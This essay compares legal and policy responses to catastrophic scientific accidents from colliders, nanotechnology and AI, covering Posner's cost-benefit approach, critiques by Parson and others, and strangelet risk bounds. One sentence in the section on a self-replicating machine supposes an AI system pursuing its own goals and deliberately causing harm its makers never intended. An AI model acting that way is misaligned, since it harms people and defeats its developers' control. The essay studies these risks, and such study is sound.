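# Particle accelerators, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence compared: legal and policy frameworks for catastrophic scientific accidents

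## Why a judge wrote about the end of the world

Some research and new technologies could cause an accident large enough to end advanced civilization or the human species. Writers on the subject call this a catastrophic risk. The chance is often very small, and its exact size is often unknown. In 2004 the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner grouped some of these risks as "scientific accidents", meaning unintended catastrophes that research or new technology might cause, and gave examples from particle accelerators, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

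A collider is a particle accelerator that collides two beams of particles at close to the speed of light so that physicists can study what comes out. A self-replicating machine, the feared product of advanced nanotechnology, is a device that builds copies of itself from surrounding material, so its numbers can grow exponentially. A superintelligence is an artificial system much more capable than humans at almost all intellectual tasks. When Posner wrote, physicists had been running colliders for decades, but nobody had built a self-replicating machine of this kind or a superintelligence.

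### The judge

Posner, who died on 10 November 2026 at the age of 87, was a lawyer with no training in physics, engineering or computer science. He was president of the *Harvard Law Review*, according to Harvard Law School's *Richard Posner ’62, influential judge and pioneer of law and economics, dies* (2026), and became a professor at the University of Chicago in 1969. President Reagan appointed him in 1981 to the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, one of the federal courts directly below the Supreme Court. He stayed until 2017 and wrote about 3,300 opinions, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Law School Mourns the Passing of Richard A. Posner* (2026).

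Posner's scholarly reputation came from *Economic Analysis of Law* (1973), a founding text of law and economics. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a colleague at Chicago, says Posner asked what a legal rule does to people, such as what happens after a city adopts rent control. Sunstein recalls in *On Richard Posner* (2026) that law professors before Posner often skipped that question and asked what values a rule embodied. In the University of Chicago Law School's *The Many Sides of Richard Posner* (2026), fellow judge Frank Easterbrook calls Posner an "economic imperialist" who thought economics could analyse everything, including family life.

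Catastrophic risk was a fairly short step for Posner, because accident law already had a formula for harms that may never happen. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The environmental policy scholar Edward Parson points out in *The Big One* (2007), his long review of Posner's book on catastrophe, that one of the book's main calculations is a variant of Hand's rule, which Posner had analysed in 1972. Courts normally apply the rule after an accident, when there is a victim to compensate. After an extinction there would be no victim to sue and no court to hear the case, so somebody has to weigh the precaution against the expected harm beforehand.

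### What prompted the book

Oxford University Press published Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in November 2004. *Risky Business* (Rosen, 2004) reports that Posner credited Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* with prompting the book. The novel imagines human extinction in a near future of bioterrorism and uncontrolled technological advance. Posner also drew on real events.

In 1999, a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, raised fears about strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of quark matter that, if stable and negatively charged, might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets until nothing else remained of the Earth. The laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked a committee of physicists under Robert Jaffe to assess the danger before he would let the machine run. The committee found the risk slight,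 and the collider started up in 2000. Posner objected that the committee never compared the risk with the value of the experiments, and he tried to calculate the comparison himself. He repeats the objection in "Public policy towards catastrophe", his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

He took his account of the strangelet from the British cosmologist Martin Rees, whose *Our Final Century* had appeared in 2003. Rees thought such a disaster exceedingly unlikely, but he did not consider even one chance in 500 million a year wholly negligible when the loss would be total. In his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic, Rees argues that the possible scale of accidents has grown. A boiler explosion in the early days of steam was horrible, but the harm it could do was limited, whereas the harm from some newer technologies could extend to the whole world.

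The third influence was the American argument over security and liberty after the attacks of September 2001. Posner thought civil libertarians had failed to grasp what a terrorist with a biological weapon could do, and he drew conclusions that many readers disliked. WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), a page for a radio interview with him, lists torture and limits on what foreign students may study among the measures he was open to. Parson agrees that the country had not properly weighed liberty against security, but finds Posner one-sided because he says almost nothing about whether security officials can be trusted with the powers he would give them. Parson is more favorable on a related point that bears on all three technologies. Some scientists assume that a free society must leave research entirely free, whatever the consequences. Posner treated that freedom as one interest among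 several, and Parson thinks a lawyer's perspective was useful there.

### Four claims, and one weak one

The book works through four dangers in detail: asteroid impacts, the strangelet accident, climate change and bioterrorism, one from each of the four classes into which Posner sorts catastrophes. Self-replicating machines and superintelligent ones get much shorter treatment, because he judged that they needed decades of further science before they became real threats. Parson finds four broad claims in the book:

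1. These risks are likely enough to deserve serious examination, and some are growing more likely.
2. They get less attention than their severity warrants, partly because psychological, cultural and social factors make it hard to think clearly about them.
3. A simple framework built on cost-benefit analysis is useful for examining them, even when the probabilities and losses are only wide bounds or slightly informed guesses.
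4. That framework suggests that society should do substantially more to avert them.

Parson accepts that the risks are real, that they get too little attention and that more should be done. He does not accept Posner's claim about a common framework, which he calls "a sketch so rough as to be nearly useless" and which Posner applies unevenly. The case for doing more still holds up because Posner repeatedly uses arguments specific to asteroids, climate or germs.

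If Parson is right, very little can be learned about AI from the fact that it belongs to the same class as colliders. A sound argument for caution about one technology would have to be made again for the next, from the facts.

Other outsiders, trained in law, economics or policy rather than AI, have also taken up such questions. Sunstein has written for years on worst cases and on how much precaution they justify. Eric Johnson, an American law professor, asked how a judge should handle a lawsuit to stop a collider. Grant Wilson, a lawyer, looked at what international law could do about dangerous emerging technologies. The economist W. Kip Viscusi has spent decades measuring what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. He has also worked with Richard Zeckhauser, a Harvard scholar of economics and public policy, on how people judge catastrophes.

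A judge writing about these risks has to rely on others for the science, and this can show in the writing. Parson complains that long passages of *Catastrophe* read like unprocessed notes from a team of research assistants. But the judge also asked what the public was getting from Brookhaven in return for the risk, a question the physicists had not raised.

### The arithmetic of rare disasters

Four ideas carry most of the reasoning about these risks, and none of them needs more than school mathematics.

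*Expected cost* is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Posner's *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006) illustrates this with a tsunami like the one that struck the Indian Ocean in December 2004. If such a tsunami comes once a century on average and kills 250,000 people, the expected toll is 2,500 deaths a year, which is the figure to weigh against the yearly cost of protection. Posner thinks that sirens, broadcast warnings and teaching people what it means when the sea suddenly draws back would easily justify their cost, but that moving everybody away from the coast mostly would not.

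To compare deaths with dollars, economists use the *value of a statistical life*. The name is misleading, since nobody is pricing a particular person. If someone will pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the value is $70 divided by 1/100,000, or $7 million. Together, 100,000 such people would pay $7 million for a measure that, on average, saves one of them. Posner took the $7 million figure from Viscusi and Joseph Aldy's survey of studies, where it is the median for American workers in their prime. He warned that the value rises with income, so it does not transfer to poor countries, and that most of the studies cover risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, far from the odds that physicists discuss.

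*Discounting* converts future money into its present value, on the principle that a dollar next year is worth a little less than a dollar now. The present value of $1 a year for ever is $1 divided by the discount rate, which is $25 at 4 per cent and $100 at 1 per cent. Posner points out in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic that $25 is also the total from counting the next twenty-five years in full and ignoring everything afterwards, while $100 is the total for a full century. Choosing a discount rate is therefore partly choosing how many generations count. Posner remarks that we are grateful the Romans did not exterminate humanity when their empire was failing. He leaned towards 1 per cent and thought even that might be too high, since most people care somewhat whether civilization survives beyond their grandchildren.

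The last idea causes the most trouble. An *upper bound* is a number that a probability is shown not to exceed, which is different from a best estimate. Suppose 1,000 lorries have crossed a new bridge safely. If the chance of collapse were 3 in 1,000 per crossing, a run of 1,000 safe crossings would happen only about one time in twenty. An inspector can therefore be fairly confident of an upper bound of 3 in 1,000. An engineer who knows the steel might give a best estimate of one in a billion, which fits the safe crossings just as well.

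Posner had two upper limits for the yearly chance of a strangelet disaster at the Brookhaven collider. He reports that Jaffe's committee put it at no more than about 1 in 5 million, and the physicist Arnon Dar and his colleagues at no more than about 1 in 500 million. He adopted 1 in 10 million as a "best guess", while admitting that it really was a guess. But picking a number between two upper limits does not produce an estimate, because the true probability could be far below both, or even zero.

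### Why governments look away

The countries around the Indian Ocean had no warning sirens, even though sirens would have been a bargain. In the Bostrom and Cirkovic chapter, Posner's explanation starts with politicians' terms of office. A disaster that comes once a century is unlikely to come in any given decade, so an official who ignores it will probably have left office before it happens. He gives the example of New Orleans, which flooded in 2005. The Army Corps of Engineers had put the chance of such a flood at 0.33 per cent a year. That is almost 10 per cent over thirty years, which ought to worry a city, but only a little above 1 per cent over a four-year term, a risk a mayor can accept.

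Central governments also have so much to deal with that officials ignore any risk below some threshold. Posner's example is asteroids. At the time, NASA spent about $4 million of its annual budget of more than $10 billion on mapping the large ones that pass close to the Earth, although early detection could give years of warning.

Free riding is also a problem when a danger is regional or global. Smaller and poorer countries may hold back in the hope that larger and richer ones will pay, and the richer ones, expecting this, hesitate to reward it. Posner adds that weak or corrupt governments in poor countries may be unable to take precautions that are plainly worth the money, and that even a well-run poor country will spend less per head on safety than a rich one, because the value of a statistical life rises with income.

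In this account, the mayor, the official and the small country all respond sensibly to their own incentives, and the result is still bad. The 2004 book had put more weight on error. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, picks out the American public's ignorance of science, an eagerness to dismiss the dangers of something that has done so much good, and fatigue with failed prophecies, such as Carl Sagan's 1991 warning that burning oil fields in the Gulf could ruin harvests across much of the northern hemisphere. Posner also blamed science fiction, and Publishers Weekly's 2004 review of *Catastrophe* credits him with noticing that films in which somebody always saves the world dull the audience to the real possibility. Stone found it odd to see so much psychology in a writer who had long defended the assumption that people are rational. The two accounts also call for different remedies,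 because better schooling might reduce ignorance but would not change the behavior of a mayor who already understands the odds.

The incentive account fits tsunamis and asteroids better than it fits scientific accidents. Tsunamis and asteroids are natural hazards, which governments neglect by not spending money. At Brookhaven the government was paying for the hazard itself, and the available precaution was to stop. The reasons about poor countries don't apply, since rich countries build the colliders and most of the advanced computers. Free riding is still a problem, and a more severe one, because a country that gives up a line of research bears the whole loss but shares the added safety with everyone else, and it gets little of that safety if a rival continues.

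## How the risks were sorted, and what response each class suggests

In *What are the catastrophic risks, and how catastrophic are they?*, the opening chapter of his book, Posner sorts catastrophes by cause. He starts with natural catastrophes (such as a tsunami), then divides man-made ones into scientific accidents (such as one at a particle collider), other unintended catastrophes and intentional catastrophes. The categories depend mostly on whether people caused the disaster and whether they meant to. Lawyers make similar distinctions between acts of God, accidents and deliberate wrongs.

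Scientific accidents are harder to distinguish from the other unintended catastrophes, which Parson describes as consequences of productive human activity. Global warming is the main example. But cars and power stations are technology too, and they seem to fall outside the scientific accidents only because they are old and ordinary, while colliders and nanomachines are new. Even novelty is an imprecise test, since Posner includes genetically modified crops among the scientific-accident risks, although farmers were already growing them.

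### What he put in each class

Posner's natural catastrophes include pandemics, volcanoes, earthquakes and asteroids, but he treats only asteroids as a real threat to the species. He writes that the influenza of 1918 and 1919 spread so far because most victims did not fall seriously ill at once and kept mixing with healthy people, and he accepts that a deadlier strain may appear. But Stone reports that Posner thinks natural disease is very unlikely to wipe out humanity, because medicine has improved and a germ that kills its host too quickly has trouble reaching the next one.

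Among scientific accidents other than the strangelet, Posner mentions a black hole that might sink from Long Island to the center of the Earth and consume the planet, and a collapse of the vacuum that would destroy every atom in the universe. He adds self-replicating nanomachines, genetically modified plants and animals, and AI. Stone draws a parallel between modified salmon, which may outcompete wild salmon if they escape, and robots, which may some day outcompete people.

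Global warming and the loss of species are both unintended catastrophes outside the laboratory, though Posner drops the loss of species as too small. His main intentional catastrophe is bioterrorism.

Parson complains that Posner's threshold for a catastrophe varies. Posner's climate disaster permanently cuts economic output by 20 per cent, while his collider disaster destroys the Earth. Parson also doubts that the worst case is always the one to plan for. With climate change and bioterrorism, most of the expected loss may come from medium-sized disasters, which are more likely.

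The classes also overlap. Posner suggests that an asteroid strike and global warming might combine to cause a catastrophe that neither would cause alone. A new influenza strain could fall into any of three classes, depending on how it reaches people. It is a natural catastrophe if it jumps from birds, a scientific accident if it escapes from a laboratory studying how it spreads, and an intentional catastrophe if somebody releases it deliberately, but hospitals would need the same vaccine in each case.

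### From cause to response

Posner expects the cause of a disaster to suggest the remedy. Technology causes scientific accidents, he writes in a passage that appears in *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and "slowing down technology may therefore be the right response". Asteroid strikes, by contrast, have a natural cause, and only technology can find an asteroid early and push it aside, which is a reason to develop that technology faster. Posner backed proposals for new telescopes to search for threatening asteroids. He also wanted more research into their density and composition, which people would need to know to change their orbits. When Parson reviewed Posner's book in 2007, nobody was developing a way to deflect an asteroid. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid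 and changed its orbit.

In his fourth chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner says the danger is growing because science and technology are advancing at "breakneck speed". He takes some comfort in thinking that the worst dangers are decades away, which leaves time to prepare; slower technological progress would leave more.

The "may" in his sentence about slowing technology is important, because removing a cause is not always the best way to prevent a harm. Cars cause road deaths, and most countries have responded with seat belts and speed limits, not by making fewer cars. Parson similarly argues that if no available measure would lower the probability of a disaster, nothing should be spent on trying to lower it, however terrible the disaster. Classifying a risk as a scientific accident is therefore not enough to justify slowing the technology. Somebody also has to show that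 slowing it would reduce the risk and not merely postpone it, and that the safety gained is worth more than the benefits people give up.

Posner's recommendations vary a good deal within the class. According to Stone, he concluded that the Brookhaven collider should close, at least for a time, and that the laboratory should postpone a planned upgrade while physicists learned more. He wanted farmers to keep growing modified crops because the benefits were large and the dangers unlikely. He was content to wait on nanomachines, since people would know more by the time they had to decide.

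Resources for the Future, a Washington institute for environmental economics, summarized a 2005 talk of his in *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*. In the talk, he said that a one-in-many-million chance of destroying the world was not enough of an argument to stop federal funding for basic particle physics, which he put at $750 million a year. This is consistent with his objection to one collider if he thought that machine was not worthwhile but the field as a whole was.

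According to a hostile review in the libertarian Mises Daily, Posner's remedy for scientific accidents is a federal agency that would do a cost-benefit analysis of each project. This is milder than slowing technology, because the agency might approve every project it examined.

Global warming does not fit the pattern. Technology causes it, yet Posner wanted to tax emissions largely to speed up the development of cleaner technology. A man-made danger can therefore call for faster innovation of the right kind.

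### Parson's comparison, with two more rows

Parson compared how scientific advance bears on each of Posner's four main risks and what people could do about it. In the table below, the rows marked "added" place nanotechnology and AI under Parson's headings, using Posner's descriptions and Parson's later article *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

| Risk | Cause | Role of scientific advance | Available response | Difficulty in judging it |
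|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Natural hazard | Cure | Public spending on tracking and deflection | Straightforward |
| Strangelet | Scientific research | Direct cause | Stop or restrict the research, which is feasible | Severe: very uncertain probability; what kind of society people want in the long run |
| Climate change | Avoidable by-product of human numbers and prosperity | Cure and indirect cause | Regulation; public and private spending on energy research and investment | Moderate: present against future; who bears the cost; partisan cost estimates |
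| Bioterrorism | Scientific progress together with malice | Necessary part of the cause, perhaps part of the cure | Restrict scientific freedom and civil liberties; controlling the knowledge is not feasible | Severe: what kind of society people want now; the assessment must be both trusted and secret |
| Self-replicating machine (added) | A product that escapes, or that somebody releases | Direct cause, perhaps part of the cure | Safe design rules; limits on particular products | Severe: "nanotechnology" covers many unrelated activities |
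| AI (added) | Failures or misuse of working systems; machines more capable than people | Direct cause, perhaps part of the cure | Careful design; limits on building or using particular systems | Severe: "AI" covers many systems, and the risk depends on their use |

Asteroids are the easy case because astronomers can track the objects and study the marks of past impacts. Parson puts the average toll at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all from the largest and rarest strikes. The remaining question is mostly how to spend public money well, and cost-benefit analysis suits such questions. Parson thinks it suits climate change fairly well too, because limiting it would be a familiar kind of environmental regulation on a much larger scale.

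Parson thinks it suits colliders and bioterrorism badly. With a collider, people have to weigh a tiny risk of annihilation against a long-term commitment to exploring nature, and they disagree about whether holding back would be a sign of maturity or a return to superstition. With bioterrorism, they have to weigh security against liberty now. Parson therefore pairs asteroids with climate change and colliders with bioterrorism, which Posner's classes would not suggest.

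Governments still have different options for colliders and bioterrorism. They can stop a collider because it is huge, expensive and dependent on public money. The skills a bioterrorist would use are cheap to learn and widespread, and medicine depends on many of them, so governments can't recall that knowledge and can only watch and restrict people.

In this respect nanotechnology and AI are closer to bioterrorism than to the strangelet. Some of the protection against both technologies would have to come from further technical work. Posner wrote that robots might be indiscriminately destructive "unless carefully programmed", and learning to program them carefully takes more AI research. He also cited guidelines restricting nanomachines to power sources that do not occur in nature, so that an escaped machine would run down. Engineers would have to work out how to build machines with that restriction.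 A general slowdown in research might delay these safeguards as well as the danger.

### Sorting by motive, and by who gets hurt

The American subtitle of Rees's book on the same dangers lists terror, error and environmental disaster. Terror matches Posner's intentional catastrophes, and environmental disaster covers much of what he calls other unintended ones. Error is a wider term than scientific accident because it emphasizes the person's mistake rather than the novelty of the equipment. Training, containment and double-checking work well against error because the people involved want to avoid an accident, but someone who wants a disaster will try to get around them.

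Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 volume has three headings, for risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. The editors split up Posner's class by putting AI and physics experiments under unintended consequences but nanotechnology under hostile acts. Others have sorted risks by mechanism or by novelty. The software engineer Bill Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and Wilson grouped technologies that are still emerging.

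Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, differ most from Posner because they sort catastrophes by who causes them and who suffers from them. They argue that catastrophes that differ in these ways need different responses. They separate natural from human causes, but warn that natural events usually do extreme damage only when human actions contribute. The 2011 earthquake in Japan led to a nuclear accident because people had built the Fukushima plant in an earthquake zone. When people are the cause, it matters whether a few of them could have prevented the disaster or whether it would have taken many.

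Viscusi and Zeckhauser then classify catastrophes by who causes the harm and who suffers it. If one group harms another, as BP did with its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, they call the catastrophe external. If a group harms itself, it is a commons catastrophe, named after the shared pasture that farmers ruin by each grazing too many sheep. A commons is balanced when the parties are in similar positions, and they can often agree on equal limits. It is unbalanced when the parties differ a lot, as China and the United States do over climate change, and each has good arguments for a deal that favors itself. Cooperation also depends on timing. Viscusi and Zeckhauser expect that countries would cooperate wholeheartedly against an asteroid five years away, but would argue over who should pay if it were fifty years away.

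Their remedies follow from these distinctions. Nobody can sue nature, so against natural hazards they favor warnings, building codes and insurance. For an external catastrophe with one responsible firm they propose a two-tier liability system:

1. The firm is strictly liable for all the damage, meaning that it pays whether or not it was careless, and it must prove in advance that it has enough money or insurance for most accidents.
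2. The firm pays a tax equal to the expected cost of any damage beyond those resources.

They wanted to replace much weaker rules. American law at the time capped a firm's liability for an oil spill at $75 million unless the firm had been grossly negligent or reckless, while BP set up a $20 billion fund after its spill.

The system would not work for a risk of extinction. No firm could show that it had the money to pay for the losses, so the tax would have to cover nearly all of the potential loss. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest setting the tax by auction. Other companies would bid to take on, say, 5 per cent of the losses beyond the firm's means, and the government would set the tax at twenty times the lowest bid. That could produce a sensible tax for the risk of an oil spill. But after a strangelet disaster nobody would be left to collect from the winning bidder, so companies could safely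 bid almost nothing and the tax would be close to zero.

### One machine, released twice

Suppose a company builds a self-replicating machine that eats spilled oil, and a technician releases one into a river by mistake. Posner would class this as a scientific accident. One response to consider is to slow the work until people understand the machine better, provided that the gain in safety outweighs the harm from delay. If the technician releases the machine on purpose, the damage is the same, but the case falls into the same class as bioterrorism. Posner's remedies for that class are closer checks on who may work in the field, limits on what they may publish, and stronger police powers. The research itself might continue at full speed under these restrictions.

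As Parson's headings bring out, design rules protect better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. Building a machine to run only on a power source absent from nature gives good protection against a careless technician, but much less against a malicious one, who may be able to alter the power supply first. Because prevention is less reliable against malice, defensive technology, such as a way to find and disable the machines, becomes more important after a deliberate release. Rees calls the two kinds of risk "error" and "terror", and the response shifts from safety work for the first to security work for the second.

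The change is smaller under Viscusi and Zeckhauser's scheme. The catastrophe is external whatever the technician intended, because one company has exposed many strangers to harm. If the company is liable for everything its machines do, it has a reason to guard against both clumsiness and sabotage. But if a thief with no assets steals the machine and releases it, the threat of damages won't deter the thief. The government then has to rely on protecting people and limiting the losses, much as it does with an earthquake. If hundreds of companies in dozens of countries use such machines and all are exposed to one another's mistakes, the risk becomes an unbalanced commons, which calls for an agreement that is hard to reach.

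The recommended response differs most between classes separated by motive. This makes the classification less useful for planning, because investigators learn the motive only after the release, if at all. An official deciding whether to let the company build the machine has to prepare for both an accident and deliberate misuse, and the precautions can conflict. For example, publishing the design lets outside engineers find mistakes, but it also helps anyone who wants to copy or sabotage the machine. An AI system that pursued its own goals would be even harder to classify, since it might deliberately cause harm that its makers never intended.

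### Whether the class holds together

Any danger from a collider would come from what Parson calls "the act of investigation itself". Physicists would trigger the disaster by doing the experiment, before anyone had applied the results. The danger from nanotechnology and AI comes mainly from things that people make, distribute and use. In *AI Accidents*, the policy researchers Arnold and Toner expect AI failures to do more harm as machine learning becomes part of cars, planes, financial markets, power plants, hospitals and weapons.

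This affects whether anyone can carry out Posner's suggested response. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* starts from a dilemma described by the British historian of science David Collingridge. Early on, people know too little about a technology to regulate it well. By the time they know enough, businesses and habits have grown up around it and make it hard to change. Parson then asks separately how much people know about a risk and how well they can control it.

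He finds that knowledge of the risks from dangerous research is very poor, but control over the research is strong. Besides colliders, his examples are the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in the 1970s, and later work to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals. Public agencies fund much of this research and can suspend it, and the scientists belong to small, close communities. Both biological cases led to a moratorium while experts assessed the danger.

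Parson's article lists AI and nanotechnology among "weakly defined technologies", along with genetically modified organisms, which Posner also counted as scientific accidents. Knowledge and control are both poor for this class. Each name covers many activities with different risks, so a law that covers everything under the name may restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research defined the banned work clumsily, and researchers easily got round the definitions with small advances. Posner's category of scientific accidents therefore includes one of the easiest kinds of work to stop and some of the hardest.

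Parson does not claim that strong control has led to good decisions. Experts reviewed the colliders and the early DNA work, the research went ahead, and nothing terrible happened. But if the experts knew too little to judge the risk, their reviews may have been a ritual and the good outcome may have been luck.

The line between research and products is also less clear at the beginning of a technology. A laboratory that built the first self-replicating machine just to see whether it worked would be in much the same position as Brookhaven. The same would be true of a laboratory that created a superintelligence, if the system could do serious harm before anyone used it. In both cases the experiment itself would be the hazard, and one institution could decide not to run it.

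A better argument for keeping the three together is that each involves something small growing beyond anyone's control. The strangelet disaster would be a chain reaction, as Parson points out, and a self-replicating machine would set off something similar by mechanical means. Posner agreed with the inventor Ray Kurzweil that a computer that reached human intelligence would "roar past it". People may not get a chance to learn from the first failure, which is a good reason to ask for evidence of safety in advance.

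An engineered virus can also multiply out of control, but Posner puts its deliberate release in a different class. The risk of runaway growth doesn't determine whether the right precaution is to halt the work, redesign the product or guard it. Even asking for evidence in advance is simpler with a collider, because there is only one machine and one laboratory. With nanotechnology or AI, a government must first decide which of many projects are dangerous enough to require that evidence.

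## Particle accelerators: bounding the chance of an accident that has never happened

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb met at Berkeley, and Edward Teller warned them that the explosion might set the air on fire. The atmosphere is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb made nitrogen nuclei hot enough to fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet. In *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write that Robert Oppenheimer went to see Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium laboratory in Chicago, and the two men agreed that they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, put the chance of a chain reaction very low. But when the first bomb went off in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

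A year later Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret report. Burning spreads only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, so they compared the two rates. They estimated the gain from the size of the nitrogen nuclei, which gave too high a figure. For the loss, they counted the energy that escapes as X-rays from the hot electrons, since air is transparent to those X-rays. The loss was larger than the gain at every temperature. But the ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose, so each bigger bomb revived the worry. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge used a new accelerator to measure the reaction and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the measurements mattered.

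In most later calculations, physicists likewise assumed a worse value than they believed for anything they could not measure, and checked that the disaster still did not happen. This method does not produce a probability, although a famous one is associated with the bomb. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's answer from the 1970s, that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

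The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent looked into the number in 2000. His paper *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* reports that Bethe suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". But Compton never corrected Buck's article, and Kent infers that Compton really did think a risk of that size was about the most he could accept. Kent also points out that the 1946 report expressed less certainty than Bethe did. It mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way than those it had analysed, and it called for more work.

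### The strangelet, link by link

The alarm over Brookhaven National Laboratory's new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader who worried that it might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he also discussed strangelets, comparing them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". The press took up the strangelets anyway, as Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), so Wilczek's reply seems to have started a second scare. Wilczek then joined Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss on the laboratory's safety panel.

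Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. The strange quark is a heavier third kind that normally decays very quickly. Identical quarks cannot share a quantum state, so in a dense lump many up and down quarks must occupy high-energy states. If some turned into strange quarks, they could occupy low-energy states that are still empty. In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that the energy saved might outweigh the strange quarks' extra mass, which would make a lump of all three kinds more stable than an ordinary nucleus. Ordinary matter would not convert on its own, because many quarks in a nucleus would have to change at the same moment.

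For a disaster, a collision would have to produce a strangelet that lasted, had a negative charge and kept growing. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined each of these conditions in turn in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*.

The panel considered the production of a strangelet one of the weakest links in the disaster scenario. Strangelets are cold and dense, while the fireball from two colliding gold nuclei is about ten times too hot, and the panel repeated a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace. It also had data from an older, less powerful Brookhaven accelerator, where each additional proton or neutron that stuck to a clump made the clump about 50 times rarer. The panel took each strange quark to make it another 5 times rarer. A dangerous strangelet weighing as much as 20 protons would need 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision makes a deuteron, which already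 has two of the 20 particles and leaves 18 to add, so the chance per collision is roughly 0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²², or one in 10⁴⁶. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years, so the chance that it would produce even one such strangelet in that time is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

This number is a real estimate, which the panel thought far too high, but it covers only one way of making a strangelet. In another proposed process, a hot drop of quarks slowly evaporates, losing its strange antiquarks and keeping its strange quarks. The panel argued that the fireball would expand and cool too fast for this process, but gave no figure for it.

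The panel called the stability of large strangelets "unlikely, but not impossible". Small ones are less likely to be stable because, like droplets, they have a lot of surface for their size, and surface adds energy. Theory strongly suggests that strangelets of two to six units of mass fall apart at once. In rough models, some larger ones survive for a while, but too briefly to do harm. Physicists have also found no stable strangelets in searches of ordinary matter, where they would look like abnormally heavy isotopes, such as a nitrogen atom weighing 100 units instead of 14.

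A strangelet's charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them, collect electrons and stay in the collider wall as an unusual atom. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would give no charge, but strange quarks are heavier and therefore scarcer, which leaves a small positive charge. Theorists can make the charge negative by assuming stronger forces between the quarks, but those forces also push the strangelet apart, so making it both negative and stable requires a second adjustment to the theory to offset that effect.

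The panel was much less reassuring about growth. A negative strangelet at rest would pull in a nucleus, absorb it, become positive, capture electrons until it was negative again, and pull in the next nucleus. The process might stop if the strangelet reached a stable positive size or broke up from the heat, but the panel could not show that it would, and knew of "no absolute barrier" to rapid growth. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) follows the process further. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram, the strangelet would be heavy enough to sink to the center of the Earth. At a few times that mass, it would be larger than an atom, and its charge would no longer matter. Eventually, the whole Earth might become a ball about 100 meters in radius.

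The safety case therefore depended on the arguments against the earlier links. Kent accepts that physicists generally find these arguments convincing, but adds that if the arguments were wrong, the rest of the scenario would become plausible.

### What the Moon can show

Since the theory of quark matter is incomplete, physicists also wanted evidence that relied on it less. They found it in cosmic rays, which are nuclei and other particles that travel through space at enormous energies and have been hitting other matter for billions of years. If nature has made far more collisions of the same kind than a collider ever will, without a disaster, the chance of disaster in each collision must be tiny. The same reasoning can't be applied to superintelligence, because no such record exists for it.

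Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this cosmic-ray argument in 1983 to argue that particle accelerators would not trigger a collapse of the vacuum. A collapse would spread at the speed of light, so any that had begun close enough to reach us by now would already have destroyed us. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred in that region of space and time. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by this number gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would trigger a collapse.

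The calculation is harder for strangelets, because a strangelet does damage only if it lands in ordinary matter and converts it into strange matter. The Moon is a good test body because it has no atmosphere. Heavy cosmic rays that reach Earth hit light nuclei high in the air, and those collisions are unlikely to make strange matter. On the Moon, they hit bare rock containing a fair amount of iron. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had taken place on the lunar surface in five billion years, at energies like those of the older Brookhaven accelerator, yet the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

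The weak point in the argument from the Moon's survival is that a collider could produce slower strangelets than cosmic rays do. RHIC collides two equal beams head-on, so their momenta cancel and a new strangelet might be almost at rest in the laboratory. When a cosmic ray hits stationary rock, its momentum carries the products forward, often at close to the speed of light. A strangelet moving faster than about a tenth of the speed of light would probably break apart on the next nucleus it hit. The Moon might therefore have survived only because its strangelets were too fast to last, a protection that would not apply to slow ones made in a collider.

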